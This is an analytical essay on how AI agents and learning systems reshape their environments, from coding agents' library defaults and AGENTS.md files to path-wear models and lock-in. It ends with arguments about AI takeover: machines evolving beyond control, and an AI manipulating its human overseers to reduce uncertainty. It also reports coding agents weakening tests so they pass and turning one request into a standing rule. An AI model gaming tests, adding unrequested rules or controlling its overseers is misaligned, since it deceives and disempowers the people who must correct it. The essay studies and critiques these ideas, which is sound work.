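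Agents working in existing projects also seem to use a wider range of libraries than models answering isolated questions. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 sets of changes that coding agents had proposed to 1,832 projects. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries. But only 1.3% of the proposals added a new library, so most of this variety probably comes from libraries the projects already used. An agent that follows a project's existing choices will keep an unusual library as readily as a popular one. The agents' own preferences should matter most when someone starts a new project, because later agents will tend to keep whatever the first one chose.

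These preferences could also change quickly. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026) cites work by Ong and Vikati, who found that the libraries Claude Code recommends shift when the underlying model changes, but not when only the surrounding tool does. An AI developer could therefore change the default for a very large number of new projects at once, in either direction. Existing projects would change more slowly because someone would have to rewrite them.

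The test suggested for recommender feeds would also work here. A company could randomly assign new projects to assistants with different default libraries, switch all the projects to a single assistant a year later, and see which projects kept a library that no longer suited them. None of these studies has run such a test.

A shared default has advantages. Twist and colleagues note that widely used libraries tend to be better maintained and produce more reliable code, and that Python is easy to read. If fifty small projects all use the same web framework, a reviewer can learn its common faults once and look for them in every project. But a single flaw in the framework would affect all fifty.

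### Instructions written for agents

People are also changing software projects to suit coding agents. Many projects now contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with instructions for agents on how to build the program, run its tests and propose changes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects checked in October 2026, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

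The median project has 818 words of instructions. About half of the projects with such files tell agents to verify their work before declaring it finished. Only about 5% of the files with rules on writing tests forbid weakening a test to make it pass, which is what the notes about test repairs led agents to do. (Language models did most of the classifying, and their agreement with a human reviewer on topics was limited, so these shares are approximate.)

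Agents also help write these files. Of the 106,279 recorded changes to the files, 24.5% were marked as involving a coding agent. The markers miss some AI-assisted work and don't show which sentences the agent wrote. Still, an agent that opens a project may well be reading rules from an earlier session of the same model. If one session turned a single request into a standing rule, as most did in the experiments of Liang and colleagues, every agent that worked on the project would get that rule from the shared file. Zarzycki's census shows that rules can spread this way, but it did not trace any rule from one session to another.

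Some of the instructions compensate for a known weakness of the models. The web framework Next.js adds a warning to these files that its current commands may differ from those in the model's training data. Zarzycki found this warning in 44 projects. The warning counteracts the models' preference for old versions, so adapting a project to an agent can make the agent's habits easier to change.

It is uncertain how much the files improve the fit between agents and projects. Zarzycki cites controlled studies with mixed results on whether the files help agents succeed or reduce costs. The files are useful regardless of the agent, because they record a project's unwritten customs where newcomers can read them and reviewers can check them.

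So far the files also seem easy to change, and projects have not been locked in to one company's format. Between January and August 2025, 73.7% of projects adopting such a file started with CLAUDE.md, which Anthropic's Claude Code reads. Since May 2026 only 17.1% have, and most now start with AGENTS.md, an open format. Of the 2,388 projects with both files, 1,540 have reduced CLAUDE.md to a pointer to AGENTS.md.

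### Websites and enveloping

Website owners can make similar changes. Under a 2024 proposal, a site can publish a file called llms.txt, with a short description of the site and links to plain-text versions of its main pages. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) calls the proposal one of the most successful standards of its kind. It also points out that the proposal helps agents read a site efficiently but doesn't help them behave responsibly there. The file doesn't specify which buttons an agent may press or when the agent needs a person's approval.

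*Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents* (2026) recommends that site owners go further by stating the purpose of each page, using clear headings and labelling content in a form that programs can interpret. Agents often fail because they misread a page or can't find the right control. The paper does not measure how many sites have made these changes. Many of them would also help people, particularly those who use screen readers, which rely on the same headings and labels.

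The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this kind of adaptation *enveloping*. In robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work, and Floridi argues that machines often succeed because people build a suitable envelope around them. A dishwasher, for example, cannot wash dishes at a sink as a person does, so it was designed as a closed box with racks and water jets, and people now buy plates that fit the racks and survive the heat.

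The Next.js warning is a good example of enveloping, and so is a website that labels its buttons for agents. In both cases people adapt a setting to something the machine does badly. Unlike the wearing of a path in a park, enveloping is usually deliberate and doesn't require the machine to act repeatedly first. It becomes entrenchment only if the machine's use of the setting leads to further changes that favour the machine and make other ways of working harder to bring back.

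That could happen on the web if agents came to do most of the shopping. A shop might stop maintaining the pages that people browse. More customers would then need an agent to buy anything, which would give the shop even less reason to restore the pages. A shop that only adds an llms.txt file does not cause this, because its customers can still use the site as before. To detect the harmful version, researchers would have to record what sites and projects remove as well as what they add, and whether anyone who wanted the old arrangement could still use it.

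---

**This note is for the editor and isn't part of the section.** I left out the in-context reward hacking experiments. The researcher reported that the research tool blocked the 2024 paper, with an instruction not to look for it at another address, and Pan's dissertation chapter republishes that paper. The researcher asked for someone to check before the chapter is used, and I can't see that anyone has done this. If you clear the chapter, the section still needs to explain output and policy refinement, the feedback cycles, and why short tests miss the effect. The passage on Floridi is based on general knowledge because none of the pages covers enveloping.

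## When an environment settles around an agent and when it does not

The cases in the last six sections differ in how easily changes to the environment can be undone. A shop can delete an llms.txt file as easily as it added one, but a path across a lawn lasts for months after people stop using it. The table compares one example from each section.

| Case and section | What changes | What carries the trace | Who benefits | Does the agent seek the change? | What ended or limited it |
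|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stubborn walker ("A simulated walker that wears a path through a maze") | Closed squares open | The maze | The walker | No | Nothing, because the path never grows over |
| The Tetris agent ("Organisms and learning agents that make their surroundings more predictable") | The board stays orderly | The blocks on the board | The agent, by its own reward | Yes | Every episode starts with an empty board |
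| Option traders ("Predictions that change what they predict") | Prices move towards the formula | Market prices and trading rules | Early users of the formula | No, they seek profit | The crash of 1987 |
| X's algorithm ("Recommender systems that change their users") | Whom users follow, and some of their political views | Users' lists of followed accounts | The accounts that gain followers | Unknown | The effect on views was small |
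| Chatbots ("Chatbots and the beliefs of the people who use them") | Writing becomes more alike, and beliefs might too | Text that later models learn from | Unclear | No | People may trust the chatbot too little for the loop to take hold |
| A coding agent with notes ("Language-model agents that meet the results of their own earlier work") | Software tests become weaker | The agent's notes and the project's files | The agent, if the measure is tests passed | No | Deleting the notes, though the weakened tests remain |

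Whether an agent seeks a change seems to have little effect on how long the change lasts. The Tetris agent works to keep its board in order, but it loses the board at the end of every episode. X's algorithm may have no goal of changing whom people follow, but users who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. Where the change is recorded matters more, since a list of followed accounts stays the same until the user edits it.

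### A small model of a path

A simple equation shows how a trace can either fade or establish itself. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. Let $w$ be the wear on a path. In each round, a share $d$ of the wear fades as the grass grows back, and the agent uses the path with probability $w^2/(1+w^2)$. If each use adds one unit of wear, then on average

$$w_{t+1} = (1-d)\,w_t + \frac{w_t^2}{1+w_t^2}$$

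The agent almost never notices a very faint path. It uses a path with a wear of 0.1 in about 1% of rounds, one with a wear of 1 in half of them, and one with a wear of 2 in 80%. Suppose that 40% of the wear fades each round, and compare two paths that start out nearly the same:

| Round | Wear, starting from 0.4 | Wear, starting from 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 1.26 |
| 20 | less than 0.001 | 1.92 |

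The first path vanishes, and the second settles at 2. The dividing line is the level at which growth and fading balance, which we find by setting $w_{t+1} = w_t$:

$$w = \frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1-4d^2}}{2d}$$

With $d = 0.4$, the two solutions are 0.5 and 2. Both are balance points, but only 2 is stable. Near 2, a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.08 in the next round, while near 0.5 it grows to about 0.12. A path that starts below 0.5 therefore shrinks toward zero, and one that starts just above 0.5 grows.

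A path lasts only if enough of its wear remains between uses. If more than half the wear fades each round ($d > 0.5$), the equation has no solution except zero, so even a deep path disappears. If 10% fades, a path that starts with wear above about 0.1 settles at about 9.9.

Each use also has to renew the trace strongly enough. If each use adds $r$ units of wear instead of one, a path can last only when $r$ is at least $2d$, so heavier boots can make up for faster-growing grass.

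Where there is a threshold, the outcome depends on history. Two identical lawns with identical walkers could end up different, with a path on only one of them, because someone once held a picnic there and flattened the grass. A visitor years later could not explain the path by studying the walkers or the soil.

The threshold comes from the assumption that the agent almost never uses a faint path. If the chance of use were $w/(1+w)$ instead, the agent would use a path with a wear of 0.1 in 9% of rounds. Every path that started to form would settle at 1.5, and the picnic would make no lasting difference. So we need to know how strongly a faint trace affects behaviour before we can assume that early accidents decide the outcome in a real case.

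### What the model leaves out

The agent in this model responds to the path at once. But in the maze of Bruineberg and colleagues, the walker's beliefs took time to change, and the walker that learned quickly never used the shortcut it had opened up.

An agent that keeps exploring can start a path or cause one to disappear. With $d = 0.4$, an agent that crosses the lawn at random in one round out of twenty will eventually make a path where there was none. But if it spends more than a fifth of its rounds trying other routes, an existing path gets too little use and disappears.

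An agent that stops exploring can settle on behaviour that looks good only because it never sees the alternatives. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) makes this precise for an agent that switches at random between several policies, each of which changes the environment. The mixture is *locally* stable if no change of action would help on average, weighting each situation by how often the agent reaches it. It is *globally* stable if no other policy, including one that leads to different situations, would have done better in the same environments.

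Mandal proves that a standard learning method reaches local stability however abruptly the environment reacts. But he constructs an example where a policy is exactly locally stable even though no mixture comes close to global stability. Suppose a commuter would save ten minutes by changing trains at a certain station, but only with the right connection. If the commuter never goes to that station, knowing the right connection has no value, and without that connection the station looks like a poor choice.

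Outside shocks can also remove a trace. With $d = 0.4$, if the park closes when the path's wear is 2, the wear falls to 0.72 after two rounds and 0.43 after three. The path recovers from a two-round closure but not from a three-round one. With $d = 0.1$, the park would have to close for 44 rounds to remove the path permanently.

*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies models that face both outside changes and changes they cause. When nearly all the change comes from outside, the paper's guarantees for retraining no longer require weak feedback, and the model's error depends on how fast the outside world changes. A strong outside trend can therefore keep a model from settling even if the model has almost no influence.

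Finally, the environment may contain other learners. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) extends the theory of retraining to many learners that affect one another's data. In its table $\Gamma$, the entry $\Gamma_{ij}$ is an upper limit on how far learner $i$'s best model can move when learner $j$'s model moves by one unit. The table's *spectral radius*, $\rho(\Gamma)$, is the long-run factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each round as it passes among the learners. If $\rho(\Gamma)$ is below 1, retraining brings all the learners to a single stable point wherever they start.

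Suppose two navigation apps each retrain on traffic that the other affects. If a change in the first app's forecasts moves the second's by half as much, and a change in the second's moves the first's by 1.5 times as much, a disturbance to either app's forecasts returns to that app at 75% of its original size. It shrinks each time and dies out, even though one of the two effects is greater than 1. If the first effect were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the disturbance would return at 120% and keep growing.

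Taking into account who affects whom can make it possible to guarantee stability under much stronger influences. Mahrous and Di Pietro compare their condition, which does this, with an older one that adds all the influences into a single number. For a hundred learners in a ring, each affected only by the next, the older condition guarantees stability only if each influence is below 0.1, while the new one guarantees it as long as each is below 1.

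Above the threshold, they prove only that no general guarantee is possible. They construct systems just above it where any learner that relies on its own observations keeps making serious errors for a long time. Other systems above the threshold may still settle.

### Which conditions have been proved

These results have very different kinds of support:

| Condition for entrenchment | Standing |
|---|---|
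| Use renews the trace faster than it fades | Follows from the path equation, and simulated pedestrians behave this way |
| Feedback is strong enough to allow more than one stable outcome | Follows from the path equation. For retraining, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that sufficiently weak feedback allows only one |
| The agent's beliefs change slowly compared with the environment | Seen in one simulated maze, for a walker that was wrong at first |
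| The agent rarely explores alternatives | Follows from the path equation when the alternatives are other routes. Mandal proves that stable behaviour can depend on situations the agent never reaches |
| Shocks are too small or too brief to push the trace below its threshold | Follows from the path equation, but is a conjecture for real cases |
| Other agents' responses strengthen the trace | Proved for some economic models, and a conjecture for most AI systems in use |

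The proofs about retraining show that if feedback is weak enough, all starting points lead to the same outcome, so an early accident cannot determine it. That outcome may still be bad, and the proofs assume that the environment responds only to the current model, not to earlier ones.

Applying a proof to a real system also requires measuring the quantities in it. Mahrous and Di Pietro explain that $\Gamma$ is difficult to measure because filling in one entry requires knowing how the first app's best forecasts would have changed if the second app had used a different model. Ordinary records can mislead because a snowstorm, for example, changes both apps' forecasts and makes it look as if one influenced the other.

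### The argument that exploiting a pattern destroys it

In the path model, use always strengthens the path. Trivedi and colleagues argue that when an AI system is deployed among people, companies and other AI systems, we should expect use to weaken the patterns it has learned. These actors notice what the system does and adapt, so the patterns stop holding, and the more aggressively the system exploits them, the sooner this happens.

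They criticise what they call *solipsistic* AI design, in which designers assume that the world doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, that it will stay as it was during training, and that other agents are just things to predict. They use the term *endogenous non-stationarity* for cases where others respond to the system's policy $\pi$ in ways that change the rules for the next state or the reward, as in performative reinforcement learning.

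The resulting loss is the *train-test-deploy gap*:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{deploy}}(\pi)$$

Here $J_{\text{train}}$ is how well the policy would do in the world of the historical data, and $J_{\text{deploy}}$ is how well it does once others have responded. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, the policy is *self-undermining* when the direction that most improves the first score makes the second one worse:

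$$\nabla_\theta J_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla_\theta J_{\text{deploy}} < 0$$

For example, suppose an online shop has always cut its prices by £10 on Friday nights. A shopping agent learns this and moves a share $\theta$ of its customers' orders to Friday nights. Based on past data, the average saving per order would be $10\theta$ pounds, so the agent should move them all. But the shop notices and reduces the discount to $10 - 8\theta$ pounds, which makes the average saving $\theta(10 - 8\theta)$. This peaks at about £3.13 when the agent moves 62.5% of orders, and falls to £2 when it moves all of them. Beyond 62.5%, moving more orders still looks better on past data but reduces what customers save.

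Trivedi and colleagues give four conditions that together produce this result:

1. The other actors respond in the way that is best for them.
2. Their responses change smoothly as the policy changes.
3. The policy exploits patterns that depend on others not changing, and it would keep improving if they didn't.
4. The others' adaptations harm the system's performance.

The proof splits the effect of a change in $\theta$ into two parts:

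$$\frac{dJ_{\text{deploy}}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{others stay the same}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j} \frac{\partial J_{\text{deploy}}}{\partial \pi_j}\,\frac{d\pi_j}{d\theta}}_{\text{others respond}}$$

The third condition makes the first part positive and the fourth condition makes the second part negative, so the total is negative when the response is large enough. In the shop example, when $\theta$ is 1, the first part is +2 and the second part is −8.

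The algebra is sound, but the fourth condition assumes much of the conclusion. Suppose the shop finds it cheaper to pack many orders at once and raises the discount to $10 + 4\theta$. Its response is just as self-interested as before, but now every order that moves to Friday makes Friday more attractive. The proposition shows what follows if responses are harmful, but not how often they are.

Even a harmful response may only weaken a pattern. When the agent in the first version moves every order to Friday, Friday is still £2 cheaper. If its developer retrained it on the new prices, it would keep every order on Friday. The policy is therefore stable, even though customers would save more if the agent moved only 62.5% of orders.

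A more capable agent might anticipate the shop's response and stop at 62.5%. Trivedi and colleagues reply that nobody has data on how a society responds to a system it has never encountered. People may also change their behaviour because they know the system is predicting it, and there are too many actors to model one by one. They add that decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling haven't made financial markets predictable over long periods. These are good reasons to doubt perfect foresight, but an agent needs much less foresight to notice that a single shop is shrinking its discounts.

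### Bad equilibria

Trivedi and colleagues also argue that the whole system can settle into a bad *equilibrium*, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. They imagine three competing AI reservation systems in San Francisco that learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking. Although each system has done its job, by the end of the evening there are empty tables in restaurants that are officially full, and hundreds of people can't get dinner.

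A set of actors may have several equilibria, and each has a *basin of attraction*, meaning the starting points from which behaviour leads to it. In the path model, every level of wear above 0.5 is in the basin of the lasting path. Deploying a powerful system may push society from one basin into another. If $W$ measures how well people do overall, the *equilibrium selection risk* of a deployment that moves society from equilibrium $E_i$ to $E_j$ is

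$$W(E_i) - W(E_j)$$

This is positive if people end up worse off, even if the system does exactly what its designers intended. Random disturbances may eventually lead back to a better equilibrium, but in some models the wait grows exponentially with the number of actors.

This second argument limits the first. Once a system has reached an equilibrium, the other actors have no reason to change again, so its patterns can last. Adaptation by others may destroy the patterns a system learned in training and then leave more durable ones in their place. The self-undermining argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a system's test scores, but a much weaker reason to expect that its environment will not settle around it.

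### When responses reinforce a trace

The economist Brian Arthur showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) that when each person's choice changes the value of that choice for the next person, chance events can lock an economy into a technology that may not be the best one. He had already set out the model in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*.

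Suppose programmers arrive one at a time, and each permanently chooses one of two libraries, A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, in each case by 11 points. Each existing user of a library adds 2 points to its value, because more users write more documentation and report more faults. At first, every programmer takes their favourite, so the lead moves back and forth at random. Once A leads by 6 users, its extra 12 points outweigh the 11-point preference for B. Every later programmer then chooses A, and its lead keeps growing.

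One library is certain to win eventually, after 36 programmers on average, but we can't predict which one from everyone's preferences. If A already leads by 3, its chance of winning is 75%. The summary *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives a formula for unequal groups. If 60% of programmers prefer A, A wins about 92% of the time, and the less popular library takes the whole market the rest of the time.

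Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse as the lead grows. When A leads by 100 users, even a programmer who prefers B would need more than 189 points in compensation to choose it. A small subsidy that could have decided the contest at the start would no longer have any effect.

The winner can be worse for everyone. Suppose A is worth 10 points plus 1 for each user, and B is worth 5 points plus 3 for each user. The first programmer chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and everyone after that does the same for the same reason. When ten people have adopted A, it is worth 20 points, but B would have been worth 35 if they had all chosen it.

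Now suppose that A and B are free servers that slow down as people join, so that each user *subtracts* 2 points. Once A leads by 6, even its fans choose B, so the lead never exceeds 6 and the market ends up split evenly, whatever order people arrive in. Arthur's example of such diminishing returns is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the best sites for dams run out.

We can therefore ask of any trace whether one more use makes the next use more or less attractive to the people who respond to it. Trivedi and colleagues collect cases as evidence for self-undermining, but their cases include self-reinforcement too. Search engines once treated links to a page as a sign of quality, so spammers created false links, which made the sign less reliable and cancelled the pattern. But Arnold and colleagues, whom they also cite, found that predictive text led people to write in more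 predictable phrases, which should make the next suggestion more accurate and so reinforce the pattern. Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high together also reinforce each other's behaviour, at customers' expense.

Whether an environment settles around an agent can also depend on how fit is measured. When traders used the Black–Scholes formula to find mispriced options, their trades removed the mispricing. As a result, the formula matched prices better but became less profitable to trade on.

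Arthur's result holds only if returns keep increasing. If a library's documentation is complete after its first thousand users, later users add little, and both libraries can survive. In his model, programmers also never switch, and nobody owns the libraries. In a real market, the owner of B could pay early users to try it. But the 1989 article finds that expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it now.

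A response that would cancel the trace if it came early can fail if it comes late. Trivedi and colleagues point out that a company can change an AI system in days, while new laws, skills and customs take months or years. In the path model with $d = 0.4$, suppose a park keeper can make the grass recover faster, so that 45% of the wear fades each round instead of 40%. If the keeper acts when the wear is 0.6, the path disappears. If the keeper waits until the path has settled at 2, the same treatment only reduces the wear to 1.6, and people go on using the path.

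## The argument that advanced AI would remake the world for its own needs

In the cases so far, people could still interrupt the process by reseeding a lawn, retraining a model or deleting an agent's notes. Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher, argues that people would lose this ability once machines could build and repair themselves. He thinks the machines would gradually change the Earth until people could no longer live on it, even if their designers had given them good goals. Remmelt Ellen, who works with Landry and explains his ideas to AI-safety researchers, calls this *substrate-needs convergence*. A system's substrate is its physical material, such as silicon in a computer or living cells in a person.

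Ellen set out the argument in *The Control Problem* (2023), and *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024) breaks it into nine steps. A shorter version has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Some artificial systems come to operate, repair and replace their own parts without people.
2. These systems need physical conditions unlike those that people need.
3. Their parts and software keep changing in ways that nobody, including the system itself, can fully predict.
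4. Variants whose effects happen to help them last or multiply become more common.
5. No control system can track and correct enough of these effects to stop the process.
6. The surroundings therefore drift towards what the machines need, and eventually out of the range that people can survive.

### What the premises require

The first premise is a forecast, because *Substrate Needs Convergence* limits the theory to fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, and none exists. People still mine the metals, run the chip factories and repair the servers. Ellen's definition doesn't require the system to be one thinking machine, so a company or an economy that had automated its whole supply chain would count.

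The second premise has the best evidence. Making silicon wafers takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person. But a chip factory can contain these conditions without harming the town outside. The conflict arises if the machines keep growing until their waste reaches everyone. In the Future of Life Institute's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, the futurist Anders Sandberg estimates that using 100 times as much energy as today would warm the Earth by about one degree through waste heat alone, however clean the energy. At 2% growth a year, that would take about 230 years, and another tenfold rise would take about 116 more. A few centuries of growth could therefore do serious damage, but only if something kept the growth going.

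The machines could also expand into space. Sandberg points out that this is harder than it sounds, because a data centre in orbit has no air or water to carry its heat away. Ellen responds that a population of machines can't decide as a whole to leave Earth, any more than an invasive species can decide to leave Australia, so some would go and the ones that stayed would spread.

The third premise, variation, is fairly safe to assume. Parts wear out, replacements are never perfect copies, and software learns from new data. Connecting an old part in a new way can also give it a new function. The coding agents that turned one user's request into a standing rule underwent a small, unplanned change of this kind.

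The fourth premise is harder to satisfy than it looks. As Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes, Darwinian selection works as well in computers as in living things. But a variant spreads only if its copies inherit the difference and it gains more from its own effects than its rivals do. Suppose a cooling pump leaks a gas that slows corrosion all over the world. Every machine lasts longer, so that pump design gains nothing over the others and doesn't become more common. Lee and colleagues found the same free-rider problem for organisms that stabilise their surroundings. Selection would instead favour a pump that obtained more material for copies of itself, whatever it did to the air. So selection gives much more reason to expect growth, with damage as a by-product, than a steady drift towards a climate that suits machines.

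The argument depends most on its fifth premise, about the limits of control, which defenders and critics both call the crux. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues only that this premise is plausible.

### Why no hostile goal is necessary

The argument doesn't depend on what the machines want. Remmelt Ellen's *The Convergent Dynamic We Missed* (2023) gives the example of *Toxoplasma*, a single-celled parasite. An infected rat loses its fear of the smell of cats, a cat eats it, and the parasite infects the cat. The parasite has no plan, and the rat, though far more intelligent, can't detect what is happening to it.

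The better-known argument for AI takeover, *instrumental convergence*, does depend on goals. Almost any goal gives a planning system a reason to keep running and acquire resources. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Ellen attributes instrumental convergence to optimisation inside the system, and substrate-needs convergence to selection from outside.

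Suppose an AI system trying to cure malaria seizes power stations to run more simulations. This is instrumental convergence, and giving the system better goals might have prevented it. An example of substrate-needs convergence would be the system's repair robots gradually changing, through copying errors, into robots that hoard spare parts. The system might fail to stop the hoarding even if it conflicted with the system's goals. Landry and Ellen therefore think that *alignment*, or giving an AI goals compatible with what people want, would not be enough.

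In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry calls instrumental convergence weak and speculative. He takes selection more seriously, but doubts that AI systems are evolving in a way that would make them dangerous. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more an intelligent agent directs it. Dog breeders, for example, can choose to breed docile animals. AI developers do something similar, so selection need not produce selfish machines, even in a ruthless market.

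This reply works only while the breeders can tell which traits they are selecting. *AI and Evolution* warns that people will copy whichever AI systems seem most successful, including those that succeed by harmful methods nobody has detected. Human Progress defends the domestication view but still advises against letting AI systems evolve in uncontrolled competition. Landry's argument begins after people have lost the role of breeder. The AI system would then have to domesticate its own parts, so the dispute again depends on the fifth premise.

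### Could a capable system correct its own drift?

A system that wanted to stay safe could look for harmful variants and remove them. A small calculation, which comes from none of these authors, shows what that would take. Let $r$ be the number of harmful variants for each ordinary part. In each generation the variants multiply faster than ordinary parts by a share $s$, and the safeguards remove a share $c$ of them:

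$$r_{t+1} = (1+s)(1-c)\,r_t$$

If $s$ is 5%, the variants die out as long as the safeguards remove more than about 4.8% of them per generation, so control can work even when it is very incomplete.

Ellen's best reply is that safeguards select for whatever they can't detect. For an undetected variant, $c$ is zero. If it starts as one part in a million and has a 5% advantage, it becomes as common as the ordinary parts after 283 generations, or about 24 years if the machines replace their parts monthly. With a 0.1% advantage, that would take more than a thousand years. Landry estimates that the whole process would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons why it could be fast, such as the ease of copying software and the speed of making hardware, but no calculation for that figure, and nobody has measured the rates that would determine how long it takes.

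Selection may also be weak among systems that receive central updates. Suppose a variant of a program grows by 5% a week, but every copy reverts to a master version after four weeks. The variant grows by 22% and then disappears, unless it can alter the master version. A critic of Ellen's post adds that copies could check one another using checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents that almost always change when the contents do. The other copies would then shut down any corrupted one.

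Ellen accepts that such methods work for flipped bits. They work less well when the software is supposed to change. A checksum can show that a program has learned something, but not whether what it learned is dangerous. It also can't show how thousands of unaltered programs will interact across an automated economy. This is a good reply to the claim that error correction solves everything, but a system could also choose to change less. Another critic suggests it could stay well within its abilities and use the spare resources for backups.

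Engineers often make reliable systems from unreliable parts. Sandberg cites John von Neumann's proof that a computer can replace one logic gate with three and take a majority vote. If each gate fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the vote itself is reliable, the group fails with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

If three gates each fail 1% of the time and the majority vote decides the output, the failure rate drops to about 1 in 3,400. Taking a majority vote among three such groups lowers it to about 1 in 3.8 million. Sandberg expects that AI systems may cross a similar threshold, beyond which redundancy makes them far more reliable. But if all three gates share a design flaw that appears once in a thousand uses, voting can't lower the failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Similarly, a variant that fools one safeguard might fool every copy of it.

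In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a defender of the argument mentions the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight. Boeing and its regulator had checks that should have caught the fault, and two earlier crashes had already made them more careful. The case shows that small lapses can combine to defeat a control system, but not that they must keep accumulating. Chip factories, for example, run for years without their errors building up to a disaster that kills everyone inside.

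In response to the factory example, Ellen argues that a factory that poisoned its workers or suppliers would soon have nobody to run it, so the human economy keeps factories tolerably safe even where no engineer has thought of the danger. Self-sufficient machines would remove that protection, leaving only deliberate control. This is the strongest part of the argument because it identifies an existing safeguard that would be lost, but it leaves open whether deliberate control could replace it.

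Sandberg has worked with Landry on the argument but doesn't immediately accept its conclusion. He thinks the outcome depends on who controls the machines and what goals and economics guide construction. Engineers can design a data centre for a desert in months, whereas evolution takes millions of years to adapt an organism. Intelligent choices could therefore outpace selection, although he expects competing agents to produce their own cultural evolution.

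If control were impossible, a well-meaning AI system might realize this and shut itself down. Ellen replies that selection among the system's parts could have removed its ability to shut everything down before it realized this. Another reply in the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* is that a shutdown might even speed up the process, because the parts hardest to switch off would have an immediate advantage. The same commenter grants that this applies much less to a system still in a laboratory than to one already spread across the world.

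### How strong is the claim of impossibility?

Ellen distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that nobody can guarantee that the risk of extinction from self-sufficient machines will stay below an acceptable limit. The stronger is that extinction becomes certain in the long run.

The two claims need very different support. If the risk is 0.01% every year, the cumulative risk is about 5% over 500 years and 63% over 10,000 years, and it approaches certainty over time. But if the system learns from its mistakes and the yearly risk falls by 1% each year, the cumulative risk never reaches 1%. To prove the stronger claim, Landry and Ellen would have to show that the yearly risk can't fall quickly enough to keep the cumulative risk from approaching certainty. The weaker claim would be enough to justify a great deal of caution.

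No mathematical proof of either claim exists. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* describes a project to construct one, with Sandberg among the collaborators. His toy model uses simple mathematical functions to represent the AI system and the control system that checks it. "Hashiness" is how thoroughly a function scrambles its input. A checker can learn from past cases when hashiness is low, because similar actions then have similar results. But when hashiness is high, changing one small detail can turn a safe action into a deadly one, and a checker much simpler than the system may have no rule for telling safe actions from deadly ones.

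A theorem about this model would apply to the real world only if the effects of an AI system's actions were scrambled enough in the ways that matter for human survival. Some effects are chaotic, but others, such as the average temperature of a gas, are easy to predict because small disturbances cancel out. The project also leaves the drift towards human extinction for later work, so a successful proof would support the fifth premise but not establish the conclusion.

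Mitchell, a commenter on *The Control Problem*, objects that the argument shows at most that control would be very difficult in practice. He can imagine simple worlds where a control system succeeds, and asks why control would fail in ours for every possible mind. He also argues that an intelligent species can collectively hold back, since most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for a very long time, although it would be useful to them. Ellen answers that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is short in evolutionary terms, and that nearly every machine would have to show restraint. But if 4,000 years is too short to count, an estimate of 500 years is hard to defend unless machines evolve far faster than human cultures do. Ellen does accept that practical impossibility would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

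The argument sometimes relies on its definitions to rule out counterexamples. When a critic suggested that an AI system could rebuild itself from biological materials, Ellen replied that it would then no longer be artificial. That may be true, but it doesn't support the claim that people would die, because a machine that changed its substrate to spare them would have solved the problem.

### Reducing uncertainty by controlling people

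The April 2026 LessWrong post *Why Alignment Risk Might Peak Before ASI* (artificial superintelligence) makes a different forecast, based on a different mechanism. It starts from the idea that an agent can plan further ahead when its surroundings are predictable. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, could search deeply because the board stays the same between moves, whereas AlphaStar, which played the real-time video game StarCraft II, had to act before the situation changed.

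An agent can reduce its uncertainty by forecasting better or by controlling more of its environment. The post conjectures that control becomes easier than forecasting as the world gets more complicated. Early farmers, for example, could grow food reliably long before anyone could forecast the weather. On this account, people developed technology to escape the control of the ecosystems that had shaped them.

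An AI system in training depends on people in a similar way. They choose its data and goals, supply its hardware and decide whether to keep it. The post infers that a system under pressure to reduce uncertainty would try to control these people, perhaps without representing them as its controllers. The post rejects cooperation as an alternative on the grounds that humanity as a whole is bad at keeping its commitments.

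The pressure would later fall. As the system gained access to data and resources that people didn't supply, they would become one source of uncertainty among many. An invented example shows how this could produce a peak:

| Stage | Share of the system's uncertainty that people cause | Share of that uncertainty it could remove by controlling them | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90% | 10% | 9% |
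| Middle | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Late | 10% | 90% | 9% |

In the middle stage, the system is capable enough to influence people but still depends heavily on them. The post's author thinks this stage may be close, and that reinforcement learning is riskier than training a system to model the world, because people set the rewards. The author predicts a fall only in the risk of misalignment, and expects the risk to human survival to keep growing as machines and people compete for the same resources.

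Several steps in the argument are weak. A system can make people's responses more predictable by doing what they ask, which is usually easier than controlling them. An AI system also deals mostly with particular companies and users, who routinely keep agreements, even though humanity as a whole can't sign a contract. The author concedes that the claims about early human thinking are contested, and that the mechanism is probably too weak to appear in current agents, whose memory is separate from the weights that training adjusts.

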